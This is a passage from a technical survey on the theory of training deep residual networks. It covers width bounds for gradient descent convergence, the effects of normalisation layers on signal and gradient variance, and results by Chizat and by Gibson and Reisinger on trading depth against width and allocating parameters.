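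Depth drops out of the width requirement partly because the proof hardly uses the residual layers. Each one contributes a term of order 1/L² to the Gram matrix, so together they contribute only order 1/L. The lower bound on the eigenvalue comes entirely from the first layer. In effect, the proof analyses the training of a two-layer network whose hidden signal then passes through a nearly fixed map.

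One step in this proof also looks doubtful. The smallest eigenvalue must stay bounded away from zero for all weights within a certain distance of their initial values. The proof compares the moved weights with weights shrunk by a constant factor, but this does not obviously cover movements of the same size that turn each neuron towards particular inputs. Gulcu's table lists n² as the best earlier width for a smooth network with one hidden layer. A bound linear in n would therefore also improve on the shallow theory, which is a reason for caution about this step.

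Cont, Rossier and Xu (2022), in *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks*, prove that gradient descent converges linearly to a global optimum for smooth activations and layers of constant width. They also show that if the trained weights, viewed as a function of layer, approach a limit as the depth grows, the limit has finite quadratic variation and so can be as rough as a random walk.

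| Result | Network | Start or branch scale | Width, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Plain linear | Orthogonal | r̃κ²d_out, and at least d_in |
| Zou and colleagues | Linear residual | Zero branches, random A and B | rκ²d_out, and at least d_in + d_out |
| Zou and colleagues | Linear residual | Zero branches, separate input and output coordinates | d_in + d_out |
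| Wu, Wang and Ma | Linear residual | Identity, last layer zero | d_in |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU residual | 1/(L log m) | Polynomial in n, L and 1/δ |
| Gulcu | Smooth residual | 1/(L√m), with unit-variance weights | n, with a constant that depends on the data |

### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales signals inside the network. The simplest kind divides each hidden vector by its length, which stops lengths from shrinking or growing at any L/m. Inputs still merge, because the angles between hidden vectors are exactly those of the network without normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length leaves its direction unchanged, and rescaling the input to a linear or ReLU layer without biases only rescales the output. In the earlier linear example of width 100 and depth 1,000, two perpendicular inputs still end up either about 0.4 degrees apart or nearly opposite.

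Gradients also still fluctuate. In a linear network with this normalisation, each layer multiplies the squared length of a vector travelling backward by a ratio of two independent variables, χ²ₘ₋₁/χ²ₘ. The logarithm of this ratio has variance of about 4/m, twice the value without normalisation. Normalisation removes the forward noise, but it raises the variance of the log squared gradient in the earliest layers from about 2L/m to about 4L/m. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from several examples at once, and versions of this normalisation that subtract the mean need a separate analysis.

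Normalisation helps much more inside a residual branch, where many transformers place it. Suppose that

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}/‖h_{ℓ−1}‖.

Every branch then adds a fresh normal vector with an expected squared length of 1, whatever the length of h. The sum of L such vectors has a squared length distributed as L · χ²ₘ/m, so its relative variance is 2/m at every depth. Since the length of h grows like √ℓ, the branch at layer ℓ changes h by a relative amount of about 1/√ℓ, so later branches have less effect even without a chosen factor such as 1/√L. For gradients, the log-variance grows only like (4/m) · log L, which is about 0.3 at width 100 and depth 1,000.

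These calculations concern untrained networks and linear branches. None of the convergence theorems in the table covers normalisation layers.

### Depth as a substitute for width

Practical residual blocks have two widths. The embedding dimension D is the length of the vector on the skip path, and the hidden width M is the number of neurons or attention heads inside a block. In the linear residual networks above, m is the embedding dimension. In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2025) asks how large M must be as the number of blocks L grows, when each block adds 1/(LM) times the sum of its M units' outputs.

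The answer is that M need not grow, and can even be 1. After a fixed number of gradient steps, and with D fixed, the network differs from its limit of infinite depth and width by at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM).

The limit is an ordinary differential equation in which depth is the time variable. A real network solves it approximately in L steps of size 1/L, which gives the first term. Each step also replaces an average over infinitely many units with an average over M sampled units. Successive blocks use fresh samples, so their errors partly cancel, and the second term depends on L and M only through the total number of units, LM. Chizat compares this with stochastic gradient descent, where many small steps with a small batch can average out noise as well as fewer steps with a large batch.

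Chizat tested the formula on a small problem with ten training examples, D = 10 and two-layer tanh blocks. After 100 steps, when the loss was close to zero, the error matched 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). By this fit, 100 blocks of hidden width 1 have an error of about 0.024. The error falls below 0.004 with either 100 blocks of hidden width 100 or 10,000 blocks of hidden width 1.

The branch scale determines what kind of training the limit describes. In Chizat's setting, the units inside each block change by a fixed amount during training as the network grows. A larger scale, up to the 1/√L of the earlier calculation when M = 1, makes each block nearly linear in its weights. At 1/√L, random fluctuations from initialisation also persist at infinite depth, as the constant 4/m indicates. Chizat cites transformer experiments that suggest the linearised regime may perform worse.

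Transformers fit this framework if attention heads are treated as the units of a block and their key dimension is held constant. The general theorem assumes that the units' derivatives are bounded and vary smoothly, which excludes even ordinary two-layer blocks. For two-layer blocks, Chizat proves a separate bound of 1/L + √(D/(LM)), assuming clipped gradients and D at most of order M. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* lets D go to infinity too, which adds a term of 1/√D to the bound.

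Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, sharpen the bound for a network's predictions. For convex losses and Gaussian weights, they prove an output error of order

1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/(LM).

The middle term no longer contains √D, because the output depends on the hidden vector along only a few directions, and errors in the other directions hardly affect it. Their theorem requires D to be at most of order M and at most of order LM^(2/3). It uses a loss-dependent distance between outputs and, like Chizat's first theorem, keeps D fixed in the limit.

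They then ask how best to allocate a fixed number of parameters P, which is roughly proportional to LMD. Adding the conjectured 1/√D term and minimising the total error gives D of order P^(2/5), LM of order P^(3/5) and an error of order P^(−1/5). The shallowest network that achieves this has D and M both proportional to L². With 32 times as many parameters, its depth would double, both widths would quadruple and the error would halve. If the error is measured in the hidden vectors instead, the best rate is P^(−1/6), achieved when L, M and D grow at the same rate.

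Gibson and Reisinger note that the quadratic rule is close to the shapes of large models in use. The rule describes how to divide a budget and does not imply that narrower residual networks fail to train. Like the joint limits for other residual networks, the bounds cover only a fixed number of training steps.
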